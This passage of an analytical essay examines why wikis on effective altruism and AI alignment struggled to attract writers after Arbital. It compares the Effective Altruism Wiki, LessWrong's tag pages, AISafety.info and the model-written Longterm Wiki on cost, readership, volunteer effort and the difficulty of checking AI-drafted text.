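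For the drive, the Forum did much of what Arbital's critics recommended, asking everyone to help and offering prizes. The results post, *Editing Festival*, lists $5,050 in awards to 13 people, given as donations to charities of their choice. Dozens of users applied at least one tag to somebody else's post. In the first week of May, users added around 100 tags a day, roughly three times as many as a month earlier. Maria Shakhova applied more than 800, although she had written only one comment on the Forum. But almost all the progress on the wiki's text came from Stafforini, his assistant and Aird.

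Tagging then fell back to its old rate, partly because volunteers had already labelled nearly every older post that had a reasonable score. The drive suggests that people will take on a task that takes a few seconds and needs nobody's agreement, but more tagging doesn't produce explanations.

Rewards did little to encourage writing. The largest prize, $2,000, went to Aird, who was already enthusiastic. He commented under the results that he had no clear sense of how good a use of people's time the wiki was, and wondered whether he was spending too much of his own on it. The Forum later let users vote on individual edits. Stafforini had expected this to make a difference, but told Sempere he didn't think it had. A similar experiment on LessWrong also disappointed the team there. Yudkowsky could reply that neither site tried his design, though votes are the easiest kind of reward for a forum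 to add.

The Effective Altruism Wiki was an imperfect test of Yuan's view, because few of the Forum's many readers reached it. Its pages had 68,627 views in the year to October 2021, or 188 a day, which is close to the number of people who visited Arbital daily in 2016. One Forum user commented that they came either to read a few posts or to publish one, and that neither ever took them to the wiki. Another had edited the Lithuanian Wikipedia because many people read it, but felt little desire to edit an earlier effective altruism wiki where nobody would comment or notice who had written what. The Effective Altruism Wiki is therefore evidence against the idea that an active forum will automatically supply editors, but much weaker evidence against the idea that writers need an audience.

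### Hours of work and hours of reading

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, estimated that people spent 1,800 hours on the wiki's pages that year, or about 34 hours a week. Stafforini was working between 20 and 35 hours a week. Sempere also gives a lower total of 1,016 hours, from Google Analytics. However, multiplying his figure for views by his average time of 77 seconds gives about 1,470 hours, so the true total is uncertain by several hundred hours.

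Sempere disliked this ratio because an experienced person was spending about an hour for every hour that mostly less experienced people spent reading. A commenter objected that time on the page is a poor measure, because they might look at an entry for 20 seconds, find a good post through it and read that for ten minutes. The ratio also improves as the pages age, since people would spend another 9,000 hours on them if they kept reading at the same rate for five years after the work stopped. But the average visit lasted 77 seconds, which is long enough to look something up and far too short to read the kind of explanation Arbital wanted people to write, which ran to several pages.

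Sempere saw two reasonable ways to interpret the first year. Hardly any wiki could be an overwhelming success that soon, so a slow start was little evidence of whether it could organise research. The first year was stronger evidence against the hope that many people would want to write for it, because they'd had the opportunity and mostly not taken it. He concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding for its future value, but that Stafforini could be doing something more ambitious.

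By then Stafforini had some burnout, which Sempere thought might come from a feeling that people did not appreciate the wiki. He had been paid a salary, but it did not bring him the thanks that Yuan got from answering questions. Stafforini appears to have stopped working on the wiki later. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), use of the Forum, which hosts the wiki, fell throughout 2024 and then held steady, while the team responsible for the Forum gradually gave it a smaller share of its resources. Nobody appears to have published later edit counts, so it is unclear whether volunteers took over any of Stafforini's work.

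### What Yudkowsky's pages would have cost

Dividing all the grant money by the words that Stafforini himself had published gives $0.79 a word. At that rate, Yudkowsky's quarter of a million words would have cost

250,000 × $0.79 = $197,500,

or about two thirds of what Arbital raised in August 2016. The estimate is very sensitive to the rate. Stafforini wrote in his own notes first and had about 200,000 words there, which brings the figure down to $0.25 a word and the bill to about $63,000. At the $1.50 that Sempere quotes for top freelance writers, it would be $375,000.

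The entries written at Stafforini's rate were also easier to produce. Most were short summaries of ideas other people had already published, whereas Yudkowsky was often working out the argument as he wrote. A company could not have hired a freelancer to write "Goodhart's Curse" at any of these prices, but it could have paid someone to write plainer versions of existing pages or keep them current.

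Upkeep would have been the larger expense over time. Sempere put the Effective Altruism Wiki's recent cost at around $70,000 a year, so Arbital's $300,000 would have covered a little over four years of similar work if the company had employed no engineers. Andreev was right that paying contributors could not have produced enough content to rival Wikipedia, but a reference work on alignment alone was affordable for a few years with continued funding.

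A separate site at least makes it possible to pay people. *Why is a dedicated EA Wiki better than adding EA content/perspectives* reports that Vipul Naik sponsored Wikipedia articles on effective altruist subjects until Wikipedia banned his top editor and its moderators froze the whole effort.

### LessWrong's tag pages

When Daniel listed the wikis that had failed, a commenter pointed out an exception. LessWrong had built a new set of wiki pages in 2020 that also served as tags, and people still seemed to be using and improving them. Daniel replied that he had not known about them.

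LessWrong's staff began by asking, in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, for a small community of users to keep the site's tags in order. On 22 August 2020 they announced that tagging progress had reached 100 per cent and planned a party. In September they started moving 573 pages, about 266,000 words, from LessWrong's old wiki, which was on a separate site.

Readers alone were not enough to keep the old wiki going. It had very little activity, even though it still got about 2,000 page views a day, more than ten times as many as the Effective Altruism Wiki would get a year later.

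After the move, the staff gave volunteers specific jobs, such as merging the text of 111 old pages into existing tags. They set up a chat group for taggers, a list of pages that needed work and a feed of recent edits. People finished the clean-up, which took dozens of hours. A LessWrong team member later said they were seeing active edits and worried much less that people would abandon the wiki, because it was closely tied to the rest of the site.

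This supports Kulveit's advice to look after contributors as well as readers. But the contributors who came from the forum mainly sorted and tidied. A tag page is useful even if it has only one sentence and a list of 50 good posts. Several readers of the Effective Altruism Wiki also valued its entries mainly for their lists of posts, and Stafforini was unsure whether longer entries were worth the effort.

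LessWrong also had a full-time team who could promote the pages and fill gaps themselves, and no published count separates the team's edits from everyone else's. The tag pages show that a wiki on this subject can survive on an active forum, but it is hard to tell how much volunteers contributed to that.

### AISafety.info

AISafety.info is much closer to Arbital in subject. Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, founded it to answer questions about the dangers of advanced AI. The project began on a wiki named after Stampy, and *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* invited students to write and organise questions and answers there. The project aimed to give newcomers a single place to start. Anyone wanting to run a similar project could have an introductory call.

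The format avoids some of the problems that discouraged Yuan. A writer starts from a question and can answer it without knowing which pages the reader has already seen. Each answer is also useful even if nobody has written the next one yet.

People write the answers on AISafety.info, which also has a chatbot, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site written by language models. Longterm Wiki's profile lists the project as active as of February 2026, with a worldwide team of volunteers and fellowships for paid editors. The profile is weak evidence about who does the work, because it is machine-written and doesn't show how many answers were paid for. AISafety.info also has an audience that most new wikis lack, through the videos of its founder, Miles. Its format, its founder's following and its paid editors could each explain why it has lasted.

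### When a machine writes the draft

All these sites needed people to do the writing. In August 2025, a LessWrong post called *Wikipedia, but written by AIs* proposed an encyclopedia in which language models would write and edit every article. Readers could only comment, and the models would decide whether to change the article in response. A shortage of volunteers would no longer limit the site, and whoever ran it could change its rules for every article by editing one prompt. Everyone would also see the same text, so a reader with a crackpot theory would not get an article tailored to support it.

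The proposal included separate versions of an article for a 12-year-old and for an adult, and perhaps for laymen and experts. These would work like Arbital's lenses, except that nobody would have to be persuaded to write the additional versions. Two months after the post, Elon Musk announced Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by his company's model. FutureHouse, a research organisation mentioned in a reply to the post, had generated an article on each of 15,616 human genes.

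Ozzie Gooen, who founded QURI and had overseen Sempere's evaluation, had models write all of Longterm Wiki, which covers AI safety and related subjects. A basic page cost $3 to $6 and a better one $10 to $30. At those prices, as many pages as Arbital has on alignment would cost about $600 to $6,000. Readers were told that any percentage or grade without a citation might be the model's guess.

Checking is more expensive. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) gives the results of an automated comparison between the site's data and outside sources, with entries dated March 2026:

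| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 8,618 | 70% |
| Only partly confirmed | 2,047 | 17% |
| Contradicted by the source | 383 | 3% |
| Outdated | 22 | under 1% |
| Impossible to verify | 1,230 | 10% |

The site also reports an accuracy rate of 96 per cent, calculated by dividing the confirmed records by the total of confirmed, contradicted and outdated ones. This leaves out more than a quarter of the data. A person who spent five minutes on each record that the check did not fully confirm would need about 307 hours, and would still be relying on the program for the rest.

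These records are also easier to check, because a source can usually settle who works at an organisation or who published a report. Checking whether a page on corrigibility states an argument fairly requires understanding the argument. Yudkowsky cites so little that an automated check of his pages would have few sources to compare them with.

One reply to the LessWrong proposal suggested starting with translation, as an easier job than writing from scratch. But AI translation has also introduced errors into Wikipedia. In 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*, Zimmerman, of the translation group OKA, conceded that errors occur even though its translators must check their work against the cited sources and senior editors review samples. Some of the errors came from people who had produced an unusual amount for the time they spent. OKA responded by requiring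 a second model to compare each draft with the original.

Wikipedia's editors went further and, on 24 November 2025, adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Models have improved since most of this happened, so the error rates are probably lower now. Readers still need a reason to trust a page, and few people are qualified to vouch for one on a specialised subject.

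Gooen's site also had the old weakness of depending on one person, even though its drafts took little effort to produce. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he wrote that for the last year the organisation had mainly been him, and that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI would have no full-time staff, though it had enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. The post names three projects that will keep running and two that will close, and Longterm Wiki is in neither group.

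The most promising use of models for Arbital's pages is probably maintenance. A model could catch the mistake about Deep Blue or suggest recent papers for *Convergent instrumental strategies*, and someone who knew the subject could approve the changes one at a time. Reviewing them would take far less work than writing the pages, but somebody would have to agree to do it.

The table compares each prediction with the four sites. "Too confounded" means that several possible causes were present at once and the published evidence does not separate their effects.

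| Prediction | Effective Altruism Wiki | LessWrong's tag pages | AISafety.info | Longterm Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two people write nearly everything (Andreev) | Yes | Too confounded | Too confounded | Does not apply |
| Opening the site and asking is enough (Arbital's critics) | For tags, not for text | Too confounded | Too confounded | Does not apply |
| An active forum supplies editors (Yuan and Kulveit) | For tags, but few forum users saw the wiki | For tags and tidying | Too confounded | Not tested |
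| Rewards bring more writing (Yudkowsky) | Not from votes or prizes | Not from votes | Too confounded | Does not apply |
| Paid writers or machines can replace volunteers | For writing, while the editor stayed | Too confounded | Too confounded | For drafts, not for checking |
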